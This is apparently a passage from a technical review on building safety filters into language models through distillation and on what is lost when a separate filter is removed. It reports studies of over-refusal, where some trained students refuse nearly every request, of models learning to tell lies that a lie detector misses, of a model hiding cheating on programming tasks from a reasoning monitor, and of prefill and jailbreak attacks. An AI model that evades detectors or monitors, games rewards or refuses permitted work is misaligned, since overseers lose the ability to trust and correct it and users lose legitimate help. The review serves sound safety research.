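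This student was better calibrated than its teacher on three of four data sets. On the fourth, a set of YouTube comments, its calibration error was 9.7%, compared with the teacher's 3.1%. After training on product reviews, it was also better than the teacher at telling unfamiliar kinds of text from familiar ones. Nemani and colleagues attribute the gains to the student's design and to stopping training early, since a perfect copy would only have matched the teacher. But this student classifies text, so a safety version of it would be a filter that takes less compute to run, not a model that refuses requests.

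### How the training loss can cause over-refusal

A badly chosen loss can also make a student refuse far more than its teacher. Strauss and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 requests from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless. Both models had instructions to refuse anything they considered unsafe. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests.

The experiment compared two kinds of on-policy loss. A token-level loss, like the one Ye and colleagues use, compares the models one token at a time, while a sequence-level loss compares their probabilities for whole answers. (Kim and Rush's sequence-level method is different, because it trains on text that the teacher wrote.)

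With the sequence-level loss, the student ended up refusing nearly all requests, both harmless and harmful. Token-level losses moved its refusal rates on both kinds towards the teacher's. Gemma models also over-refused under the sequence-level loss. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering only delayed the over-refusal, and the student sometimes refused even after concluding that the request was safe.

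The cause is what Strauss and colleagues call "future agreement bias". The sequence-level loss splits into two parts:

KL(whole answers) = KL(openings) + Σ_v q(v) · R(v)

Here q(v) is the student's probability of opening with v, and R(v) is the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's continuations after that opening. The student can reduce the second part by putting more probability on openings after which its continuations are already close to the teacher's. R is smaller for refusals, which are short and formulaic, than for helpful answers, which are long and varied.

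At the opening, the effect is the same as learning from an altered teacher:

altered p(v) ∝ p(v) · exp( −R(v) )

Suppose R is 1 after a refusal opening and 6 after a helpful one. A teacher that refuses 17.5% of the time then acts like one that refuses 97% of the time. The loss is still lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly. The distortion would disappear if the student learned to match the teacher's helpful answers, but a student that refuses nearly everything writes few helpful answers to learn from.

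Strauss and colleagues prove how slow the recovery can be in a simple navigation task, where the right path turns left at every fork. The teacher nearly always turns left, but after a wrong first turn it chooses at random. An untrained student also chooses at random, so it already matches the teacher at every fork after a wrong first turn. After one update, the student takes the wrong first turn almost every time. The number of updates it then needs to recover grows exponentially with the square of the path's length. With token-level losses, that number grows only slightly faster than the length.

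The same algebra applies when the reward is a filter's verdict. The reinforcement-learning objective derived earlier is, up to constants, a sequence-level KL between the student and the best possible student q*. If we replace the teacher with q* at the start of training, the altered target for an opening v is proportional to m(v) · exp( −b(v) · λ/β ), where b(v) is the fraction of drafts starting with v that the filter blocks.

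Suppose the original model answers a request half the time and otherwise refuses, and the filter blocks 10% of the answers. With a penalty of λ = 10β, the best possible student answers 47% of the time, but the first updates push the student towards answering only 27% of the time. Raising the penalty to λ = 50β leaves the best student at 47%, but the first updates then push towards less than 1%. A student that quickly learns to write answers the filter passes could recover, but a small model might not. A similar push towards refusal may partly explain why Ball and Haupt's smallest model, rewarded only for its filter score, learned to refuse almost everything.

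## Can one model hold the filter's function as well as its own?

Ball and Haupt blamed their smallest model's over-refusal on its limited capacity. A model may be too small to do a filter's work as well as its own, but two other obstacles have little to do with size. Safety training changes the same weights that hold the model's other abilities, so it may damage those abilities. The model also has to start answering before there is any answer to check.

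### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Busbridge and colleagues studied the effect of size with language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs that predicts a student's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of ordinary web text:

L_S = L_T + g · ( A/N^α + B/D^β )^γ

g = L_T^(−c₀) · ( 1 + ( L_T / (d₁ · L₀) )^(1/f₁) )^(−c₁f₁)

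L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the loss the student would have reached with ordinary training on the same amount of text. The remaining letters are positive constants. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

The part of the formula after L_T is the student's shortfall relative to its teacher. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, but it grows as the teacher improves, because g rises when L_T falls. For example, if the teacher's loss falls from 2.3 to 2.2 and the shortfall grows from 0.10 to 0.15, the student still improves, from 2.40 to 2.35. If the teacher's loss then falls to 2.1 and the shortfall grows to 0.27, the student's loss rises to 2.37. This effect, in which a better teacher produces a worse student, is called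 the capacity gap.

Busbridge and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a better teacher can produce a worse student. Suppose the target function is a sum of four patterns, each with a weight of 1, and the student can represent only two of them. The squares of the teacher's weights can add up to at most 1. A teacher that can represent only the student's two patterns gives each a weight of about 0.71. A better teacher represents all four and gives each a weight of 0.5. The student can copy only two of those weights, so it ends up further from the target function than if it had learned from the worse teacher.

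The gap doesn't depend on size alone. In the fitted formula, the teacher's size and training data matter only through its loss, and in a small experiment a teacher of fixed size became harder to learn from as it trained on more data. (Robust saturation, described earlier, is a similar effect under attack.)

There is some evidence of a capacity gap in safety training itself. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several teachers for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about jailbreaks. The best teacher was a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, ahead of one with 32 billion parameters and the much larger DeepSeek-R1. A 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak. It sometimes gave harmful answers, and its student did worse even after the researchers filtered those answers out. But the comparison used one student and 250 test prompts, so the exact ranking may not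 hold elsewhere.

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) argue that the capacity gap between teacher and student often matters less than other problems. They reran earlier experiments on distilling mathematical reasoning and found that most students were worse after distillation than before it, so the earlier comparisons had mostly measured which teacher did less damage.

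The researchers then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which students had a lot to learn. They saw signs of a capacity gap in 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation helped when the teachers had 14 and 72 billion parameters, but in only 2 of 10 when the teachers reasoned briefly or at length. When one teacher was much better at a task than the other, its students were at least as good as the other's, mainly because it supplied more correct examples. So a developer has reason to try several teachers, but little reason to prefer a filter that makes more mistakes.

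### When the model is larger than its filter

A guarded model is often much larger than its filter. Karne, for example, tested Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, on requests to a model with 31 billion. Busbridge and colleagues point out that a student larger than its teacher can represent the teacher's functions. With enough data, the student's loss approaches the teacher's. Before that, the student can do better than the teacher, but further distillation removes the advantage. If the same holds for refusals, training a large model for too long on a small filter's verdicts could make it worse at recognizing harm.

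These results come from models of one design that learned from the teacher's full probabilities. A filter and a chat model differ more than those models did, but Anthropic's probe also suggests that size is not the obstacle. The probe nearly matched a full classifier using only the protected model's activations, so the protected model was already computing most of what the judgement required.

Training may still fail to connect that information to what the model writes. Stanton and colleagues' image classifiers failed to match teachers of the same size, and in the multilingual study, models with 12 to 14 billion parameters also became less safe. So when a large student does badly, the training data and method are more likely causes than a lack of capacity.

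### What safety training costs

Even a model with plenty of room can lose other abilities during safety training. This loss is known as the safety tax or alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces it back to models trained on human feedback, which got worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

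tax = max( 0, J(before) − J(after) )

where J is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a very large loss of accuracy from safety training. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. In one version, each response was a direct refusal after a short, fixed piece of reasoning. In the other, the responses contained long reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science.

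| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also halved the model's accuracy, leaving it lower than before the model learned to reason. Since all of these examples contained the same short reasoning, the model may have learned to think less about everything. The training included no mathematics or science to counteract this.

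Learning 1,000 refusals is unlikely to have used up the capacity of a model this large. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives direct evidence against that explanation. It reports that LoRA made models about as safe as full training did and kept their reasoning close to the original level. The best trade-off needed only rank-1 corrections, the smallest possible. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, a rank-1 correction has 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million in the matrix itself. Learning to refuse apparently takes very little capacity, and full training changes much more of the model than it needs to.

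*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the further safety examples were from the model's own style, the more reasoning ability the model lost. Rewriting the examples to be closer to what the model would have written itself improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with training on the original direct refusals from Huang and colleagues.

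Sun and colleagues change the training step instead. Let g_s be the change in the weights that would most improve safety, and g_r the change that would most improve reasoning. For a small step, safety training harms reasoning only if the two point in partly opposite directions, which makes their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ negative. In that case the training program removes the conflicting part:

new g_s = g_s − ( ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖² ) · g_r

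If g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−0.6, 0.8), the inner product is −0.6 and the new safety step is (0, 0.8). This step no longer harms reasoning, but it is a fifth shorter, so safety improves more slowly. To limit this loss, the program picks reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety step. Sun and colleagues report that their method eliminated the tax in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. But it protects only abilities represented in the reasoning data, so a developer would have to include examples of everything the model should keep.

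### Learning from a copy of itself

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace part of the tax to training on fixed answers, even answers the model wrote itself. Ordinary training weights every token in these answers equally, although only a few determine whether the model refuses.

OPSA is a form of on-policy context distillation. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with an extra instruction c in its prompt. For harmful requests, c encourages refusal, and for harmless ones, a helpful answer. Training changes almost nothing where the teacher and student already agree.

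This works only if the instruction makes the teacher safer than the student. To choose one, Fu and colleagues had the original model answer harmful requests with and without each of 30 candidate instructions, and computed

teacher flip rate = share of harmful requests answered unsafely without c and safely with c

They then trained three models with three instructions each, with flip rates from 9% to 78%. In every model, a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful answers after training. Three instructions per model is a small test, but measuring the flip rate takes little compute because it requires no training.

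The main experiment compared OPSA with ThinkSafe on five models from two families. ThinkSafe trains a model on a fixed set of its own answers, which it wrote under an instruction to refuse and which Llama Guard passed. In the table, the safety score is 100 minus the average of five error rates, three for harmful answers and two for over-refusal. The reasoning score is the average over five tests of mathematics, science and programming.

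| Model | Safety: before | Safety: fixed answers | Safety: OPSA | Reasoning: before | Reasoning: fixed answers | Reasoning: OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 | 82.7 | 88.2 | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 | 89.9 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 |

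OPSA beat fixed answers on both safety and reasoning in all five models. The safety gains were largest in the two smallest models, at 5.5 and 8.9 points, while Qwen3-8B gained only 0.3 because it was already close to the maximum. The smallest model still lost the most reasoning, 3.7 points compared with its original version, which fits the idea that small models have less spare capacity. But R1-Distill-1.5B gained 22 points of safety and lost only 0.3 points of reasoning, so a small model can become safer without losing much reasoning.

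The safety score doesn't capture some problems. Qwen3-1.7B refused none of the harmless prompts in one test before training and 21% afterwards. In three of the five models, OPSA also did worse than fixed answers against PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the model's answers. Handwritten jailbreaks succeeded against Qwen3-8B in only 0.7% of attempts, but for 62% of the harmful requests, at least one jailbreak worked.

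OPSA's training used no filter, but the method needs labels for which requests are harmful so that it can choose the instruction. A developer could take those labels from a filter. The student would then learn from the filter's labels but not its scores, and the frozen copy would determine what a refusal looks like.

### Deciding in the first few words

An output filter can read a whole response before the user sees any of it, but refusal training acts mostly on the first few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) showed this effect of refusal training in Llama-2-7B. The chat version began its answers to 96% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. Forcing its answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate to 2.1%.

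The base model had evidently learned from ordinary text that an apology leads to a refusal, so safety training only had to make the apology likely. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the chat and base versions differed far more in their probabilities for the first few tokens than for later ones. In the reverse attack, they forced the chat model to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

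Standard training does little to correct this. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes a harmful opening, so it never gets penalized for continuing one.

Newer work finds the same pattern as the Llama-2 results. Fu and colleagues compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy given a safety instruction, and the difference peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that the first refusing word in a refusal typically appears within 20 tokens. Early choices also matter in diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports that the words fixed in the earliest rounds have the most influence on safety.

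A model could, in principle, refuse partway through an answer, since by the 200th token it has read the same text as a filter that checks the answer as it appears. But it lacks training to stop at that point. Qi and colleagues trained on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made several attacks less effective. OPSA provides similar training, because the teacher corrects whatever opening the student writes. Attacks that forced a harmful opening succeeded against R1-Distill-1.5B 53.2% of the time before training, 14.3% after training on fixed answers and 3.6% after OPSA.

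If a model stops halfway through a response, the user has already seen the first half. A filter avoids this if it checks the whole response before releasing any of it. A model could do the same only by drafting or reasoning out of the user's sight before it answers.

### Reasoning only about suspicious requests

Reasoning before every answer is a heavy computational load, especially for a small model on a phone. EASE, a framework from Shi and colleagues, is meant to have the model reason only when a request looks like a jailbreak.

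Training has two stages. The first is deliberative alignment on jailbreak prompts, in which the 14-billion-parameter model is the teacher and Llama Guard 3 discards unsafe responses. After this stage, the small model reasons about every prompt.

For the second stage, the researchers run the original small model on 10,000 jailbreaks and collect prompts it fails to refuse. The student trains on 1,500 of these with reasoning, and on 1,000 blunt harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary tasks, both with direct responses. The table compares EASE with training on direct refusals and with a standard version of deliberative alignment, which has no second stage. It reports answer length on HellaSwag, a harmless test of common sense.

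| Model | Jailbreaks succeeding: original | Direct refusals | Deliberative | EASE | Tokens per harmless answer: original | Deliberative | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% | 29 | 317 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% | 37 | 331 | 35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% | 27 | 340 | 33 |

The second stage used jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, the same collection as the test, which might have given EASE an advantage. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate was already 6.5% after the first stage, so something else, perhaps the choice of teacher, explains its improvement over deliberative alignment. The second stage mainly reduced token use. General abilities changed little, and all three models' scores on school mathematics stayed within half a point of the original. As in several earlier experiments, Llama Guard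 3 both selected the training data and judged the results.

After training, the models reasoned about 78% to 81% of the WildJailbreak prompts, at most 4.5% of blunt harmful requests, and none of the ordinary tasks. This resembles Anthropic's two-stage filter, in which a check that uses little compute selects what to examine more closely. In EASE, however, the model makes that selection at the start of its response, from the prompt alone, so a harmful request that looks ordinary may never trigger reasoning.

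Results on malicious requests from real ChatGPT conversations are consistent with this weakness. The two Qwen models reasoned about only 14% and 27% of the requests and gave harmful answers to about 12%. Llama-3.2-3B reasoned about more of them (47%) and gave harmful answers to fewer (8%), even though it had been the least safe of the three on these requests before training. Anthropic's first stage can also miss harmful requests, but it keeps checking as the answer appears, so it can still catch a request that looked harmless at first.

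## What is lost when the filter and the model become one layer?

A filter gives a system a second chance to stop a harmful answer. A developer who distills the filter into the model and then removes the filter gives up that second chance. How much protection is lost depends on how often the two layers would have failed on the same inputs. The closest measurements come from stacks of separate safeguards and from models trained against a detector, so they are only indirect evidence about distilled models.

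### Two layers on the same input

Suppose the filter reads the prompt, so that it and the model judge the same input. The model fails on a share p₁ of harmful prompts by answering them, and the filter fails on a share p₂ by letting them through. A harmful answer reaches the user only if both fail, which happens with probability

joint failure = p₁p₂ + r · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here r is the correlation between the two layers' failures, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always coincide. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, which is the joint failure rate minus p₁p₂, all divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

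If each layer fails on 10% of harmful prompts, p₁p₂ is 1% and the square root is 9%.

| Correlation r | Both layers fail | One layer left | Share of the model's failures that the filter catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 10% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0% |

If the filter and the model fail independently, removing the filter makes harmful answers ten times as common. If their failures have a correlation of r = 0.5, removing it nearly doubles harmful answers. At r = 1, removing it changes nothing, because the filter blocked only prompts that the model would have refused.

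Distillation is meant to compensate for the loss of the separate filter by lowering the model's own failure rate. To match the old system, the student could fail on only 1% of harmful prompts if the two layers failed independently, but on 5.5% if their failures had a correlation of 0.5. The filters most worth distilling, those that catch what the model misses, are therefore also the hardest to replace.

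When the model and the filter fail at different rates, a moderate correlation between their failures can also mean that the filter adds no protection. If the model fails on 10% of harmful prompts and the filter on 30%, the correlation can't exceed 0.51. At that value, the filter misses every harmful prompt the model answers.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to alignment techniques in general. Karne found that models and filters miss many of the same softly worded requests, which is some reason to expect their failures to overlap.

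### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to measure the overlap under attack. They argue that earlier discussions mixed up three quantities:

- how often the same harmful requests can get past two safeguards when the attacker writes a new prompt for each one
- how often two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which is what the formula describes
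- how often an attacker succeeds against the whole stack

An attacker might get a request past one safeguard with a story and past another with a technical question, and still have no single prompt that gets past both.

The main experiment tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. Two checked surface features of the prompt, and two were probes on Vicuna's activations. The others were a guard model with 8 billion parameters, a system prompt that encouraged refusals, and a method that altered several copies of the prompt and took a majority vote among the responses. An automated attack targeted each safeguard separately, searching for a successful prompt for each of 100 harmful requests. The researchers repeated the whole search three times.

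For the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlation between the requests that got through was 0.49 to 0.65. This is weak evidence of shared blind spots, because when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against Vicuna with no safeguard, the two runs had a correlation of 0.620. Only five of the 21 pairs exceeded this control, by at most 0.026, and the three estimates of the control differed by up to 0.094.

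Much of the correlation seems to arise because some requests get through easily whichever safeguard is in place. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation, so the study gives no evidence that any particular pair of safeguards shares a blind spot. But the cause matters little to a developer deciding whether to remove a layer. When two layers fail on the same prompts, the second adds equally little protection whether the layers share a blind spot or the prompts are hard to block.

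To measure how often the safeguards failed on the same prompts, the researchers ran 800 of the attack prompts through each one. Four of the seven safeguards returned Vicuna's own answer to at least 770 of the prompts, so their failures overlapped almost completely. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800.

The guard model was also the only safeguard that reduced attack success substantially, from 74% to 3%. The next best reduced it to 65%. The guard model did worse against a second kind of attack, in which a language model rewrote the requests. It let through 19% of attempts, even though this attack tried a median of only 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first.

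The second attack succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard and 19% with the guard model, so the guard model hardly helped against it. This comparison is rough because each set-up had its own search. According to the other test, removing the guard model would raise attack success much more, from 3% to 74%.

Testing the layers one at a time also made the stack look more effective than it was. Without the guard model, 47% of requests got past all six remaining safeguards when each was tested separately. When the attack targeted all six together, 57% got through. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so stacking helped, but less than the separate tests suggested. Attackers can also defeat a pipeline in stages.

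Extra layers also caused more false refusals. The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, while Vicuna alone refused 8. The 83 included 23 that no safeguard refused on its own.

On harmless inputs, it is better for filters to make the same mistakes. Two filters that each block 1% of harmless prompts block almost 2% together if their mistakes are independent, but only 1% if their mistakes coincide. Removing an independent filter therefore prevents more wrongful refusals than removing one whose mistakes overlap with the other's, but it also removes more protection.

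The age of the target models limits how far these results apply. The second target, Llama-2-7b-chat, is also from 2023. It refused so much that the first attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests even without any safeguard, and the estimates of the control correlation, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, were too unstable to use for comparison. The problem would be worse for a current model behind a strong filter, because failures would be too rare to estimate a correlation between them.

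### Rules and language models

The safeguards around Vicuna mostly failed together or did nothing. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of checks on AI agents, Yang (2026) found a pair whose failures were close to independent. Each check allows or blocks an action, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes it. One check was a list of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang tested them on 1,119 actions, 560 of which they should have blocked.

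To compare pairs with different error rates, Yang converts each joint failure rate into a number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint failure) / ln(g), with g = √(p₁p₂)

If n independent layers each failed at rate g, they would all fail together at rate gⁿ. The formula solves for n, so two independent layers score 2, and the example above with r = 0.5 scores 1.26.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Layers |
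|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |

The two judges' failures have a correlation of about 0.43. Removing one of them would double the share of dangerous actions that get through, from 5.2% to 10.5%. Removing the judge from the other pair would raise it about tenfold, from 1.3% to 13.4%.

Choosing a judge from another company barely helped. Pairing a DeepSeek judge with each of the other judges gave the equivalent of 1.31 to 1.43 layers. A student trained on a filter's verdicts presumably resembles that filter even more than two unrelated language models resemble each other, so keeping both may add little over keeping one. Distillation also makes jailbreaks transfer more easily between models.

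A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much protection it added. An extra set of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's misses by at least a fifth, but the judges would have stopped every action it newly caught. Similarly, a distilled student may score better on a refusal benchmark by learning to refuse requests that the filter already blocks, which adds no protection while the filter stays in place.

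Yang's result doesn't mean that a list of rules is a good replacement for a filter. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set of cloud and identity-management actions they were not written for. On risky code collected by another team, every check missed most cases, and the rules were only about halfway between full overlap with the judges and independence from them. The tests also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

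### Keeping the filter after training against it

A developer can also train the model on the filter's judgements and leave the filter in place. Training changes which unsafe drafts reach the filter, so this option may be less safe than it sounds.

In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 drafts are unsafe and the filter catches 180 of them. Suppose training against the filter cuts the unsafe drafts to 30, and the filter catches only 12 of those. These figures are invented.

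| Set-up | Unsafe drafts | Blocked by the filter | Reach the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 200 | – | 200 |
| Original model with filter | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Trained model with filter | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Trained model alone | 30 | – | 30 |

The model now produces 85% fewer unsafe drafts, but only 10% fewer reach the user. The filter's weights haven't changed, but its catch rate has fallen from 90% to 40% because training removed mainly the drafts the filter could catch. At the old catch rate, only 3 unsafe drafts would have reached the user. If the developer now removed the filter, all 30 would, which is more than reached the user before training with the filter in place.

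The idealized reinforcement learning derived earlier does even worse. With a very large penalty and all prompts alike, about 24 of every 1,000 drafts are unsafe, and the filter blocks none of them.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards from Jev, a commercial classifier that gives the probability that a response is harmful. Other models, not used in the training, labelled the responses, so the researchers could count the harmful ones that Jev passed with high confidence and that a filter based on Jev would therefore let through.

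When the reward was Jev's probability, such responses became rarer in all 11 runs, according to the main labelling model. In the main run, they fell from 1.48% of responses to harmful prompts in the first 50 training steps to 0.54% in the second half of training. But in most comparisons they made up a growing share of the remaining harm. The illustration shows the same pattern, with a much smaller benefit for the user.

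A yes-or-no reward had the opposite effect. The researchers rewarded Llama for any response that Jev scored below 0.5, and the harmful responses that Jev confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. Yet the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 29% to about 16%. A developer who looked only at that benchmark would have seen a safer model and missed that a filter based on Jev had become less useful for catching its harmful responses.

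One likely reason is that a yes-or-no reward carries little information. The training method compares eight responses to each prompt, and for 92% of harmful prompts all eight earned the same reward, so there was nothing to learn from. When the reward was a probability instead, this happened for 70–75% of them.

The choice of classifier also seems to matter. When WildGuard's probability was the reward, there was no clear change in the harm that WildGuard passed, according to one labelling model. According to another, it rose in both runs, from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of them. Most of the responses behind this increase opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they asked for.

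These percentages probably overstate the real harm. Two people checked 200 late responses. Of those that Jev had confidently passed but the main labelling model had flagged, only 13% were harmful according to the final labels. The annotators often disagreed with each other, so much of the blind spot may consist of borderline cases.

Replacing Jev with another filter would not fully restore the second layer. In a test before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of those 30, but it would have missed only about 3 if its errors were independent of Jev's.

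### When the model learns to get past the detector

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, nothing rewarded the model for giving harmful answers. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied a harder case, in which the model gained from lying about facts in the prompt as long as the detector missed the lie. The training labels gave a truthful answer a score of 1, a lie that the detector caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2.

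If the detector catches a share d of lies, the average lie is worth

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

This is less than the value of the truth whenever d is above one third. At d = 0.7 the average lie is worth −0.1, so a model that lied at random would soon learn to stop.

In the experiment, however, reinforcement learning produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. They had learned to tell the lies that the detector missed. When the detector caught more than 90%, the models generally ended up honest. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model also helped, as did training on a fixed set of answers, which gives the model less chance to discover which lies the detector misses.

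Many of the lies that evaded the detector still scored higher than honest answers. An operator who had kept the detector could therefore have caught them by lowering its threshold, though this would also have caused more false alarms.

Updating the detector during training can prevent much of the evasion. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) took models with little or no tendency to refuse and trained them against probes on their activations. When the probes stayed fixed, the models soon satisfied them completely, but their average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell substantially when the probes were repeatedly retrained as the models changed.

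New probes also worked on the models trained this way. Given one harmful and one harmless example, the probes scored the harmful one higher 85–90% of the time, about as often as on the original models. But the models rarely learned to refuse outright. Many of their answers to harmful requests were garbled or changed the subject.

Training against one detector can weaken a different one. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a small model to prefer responses that a text classifier rated less toxic. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 11%, but newly trained probes then ranked a toxic response above a harmless one only 77% of the time. When the training signal came from a probe instead, the figure was 93%, although toxicity fell a little less. Each method had only one training run, so the difference could be partly chance.

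Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, studied an extreme case, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Further training without the monitor raised this to 37%, with false alarms on 4% of honest solutions. So a developer can partly undo the damage, but a filter in this state contributes far less than its original test results would suggest.

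### Records, updates and faults in the model

One loss that a failure rate doesn't measure is the record of blocked attempts. Each time a filter blocks something, the system can log the prompt, the score and the account. An operator can then notice that one account has triggered 200 blocks in an hour, or collect the attempts as training data for the next version. A model's refusal is ordinary text, so the operator would need another classifier to find and sort refusals among millions of conversations. That classifier could run later, though, and wouldn't have to block anything.

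A log is also more useful if it shows which version of the filter made each decision. When Yang collected verdicts from one of the judges, a different version from the one requested answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each call.

A separate filter is also easier to update than a distilled student, which the developer has to train again and then retest on its other abilities. When a new version of Jev came out, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their test items for 14 cents. The two versions agreed on at least 98% of the items in each data set. But updating a filter doesn't necessarily fix its errors. In one test, the new version still confidently passed 29 harmful responses, compared with 30 for the old one.

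The last thing lost is a check that keeps working when something goes wrong with the model. Budathoki and colleagues found that ordinary training on harmless tasks can weaken a model's refusals. A filter with its own weights would be unaffected, but safety built into the model has no such backup. Yang assumes this kind of failure by treating the agent as already compromised, and each of Yang's checks evaluates the proposed action without relying on the agent's own judgement of it.

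Some filters depend on the model more than others. A probe reads the model's activations, so a prompt that misleads the model can also mislead the probe. One of the probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed used to guard Vicuna blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts but none of the 300 that the first attack produced. Anthropic's latest system also relies on a probe to select which exchanges go to the full classifier. If an attack or a fault changed the activations enough to hide harm from the probe, the full classifier might never check the exchange.

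## When should safety be built in, and when should the filter stay?

The case for removing a filter depends on where the model runs. The table compares four kinds of deployment.

| Deployment | Who can remove the filter | Cost of running it | How fast policy can change | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer | About 1% to 25% more compute | At once, for every user | A harmful answer that the developer can log and act on |
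| Model on a phone | The manufacturer, or an owner who takes control of the software | About twice the memory and compute | With the next software update | A harmful answer that the developer may never see |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads them | Falls on whoever runs the model | Not at all for existing copies | Lasting access to a harmful ability |
| Robot or agent | Whoever controls the machine | A delay before each action | Site by site, as tasks change | Injury, damage or deleted data |

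### Hosted models

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so users can't remove its filter. The main argument against keeping the filter is the extra compute it needs, which was about a quarter more with Anthropic's first classifiers. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for options between a full second model and no filter.

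They decided against training the main model to do the filter's job. Such training could damage the model's other abilities, make the safeguard harder to patch, and complicate an already complex training process. Their monitors instead reuse the main model's computations without changing what it writes.

The smallest monitors are probes on the model's activations. A probe that averages over the whole prompt can miss a short dangerous passage in a long text, so one version keeps a running score:

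running score at token i = 0.5 · (score of token i) + 0.5 · (running score at token i − 1)

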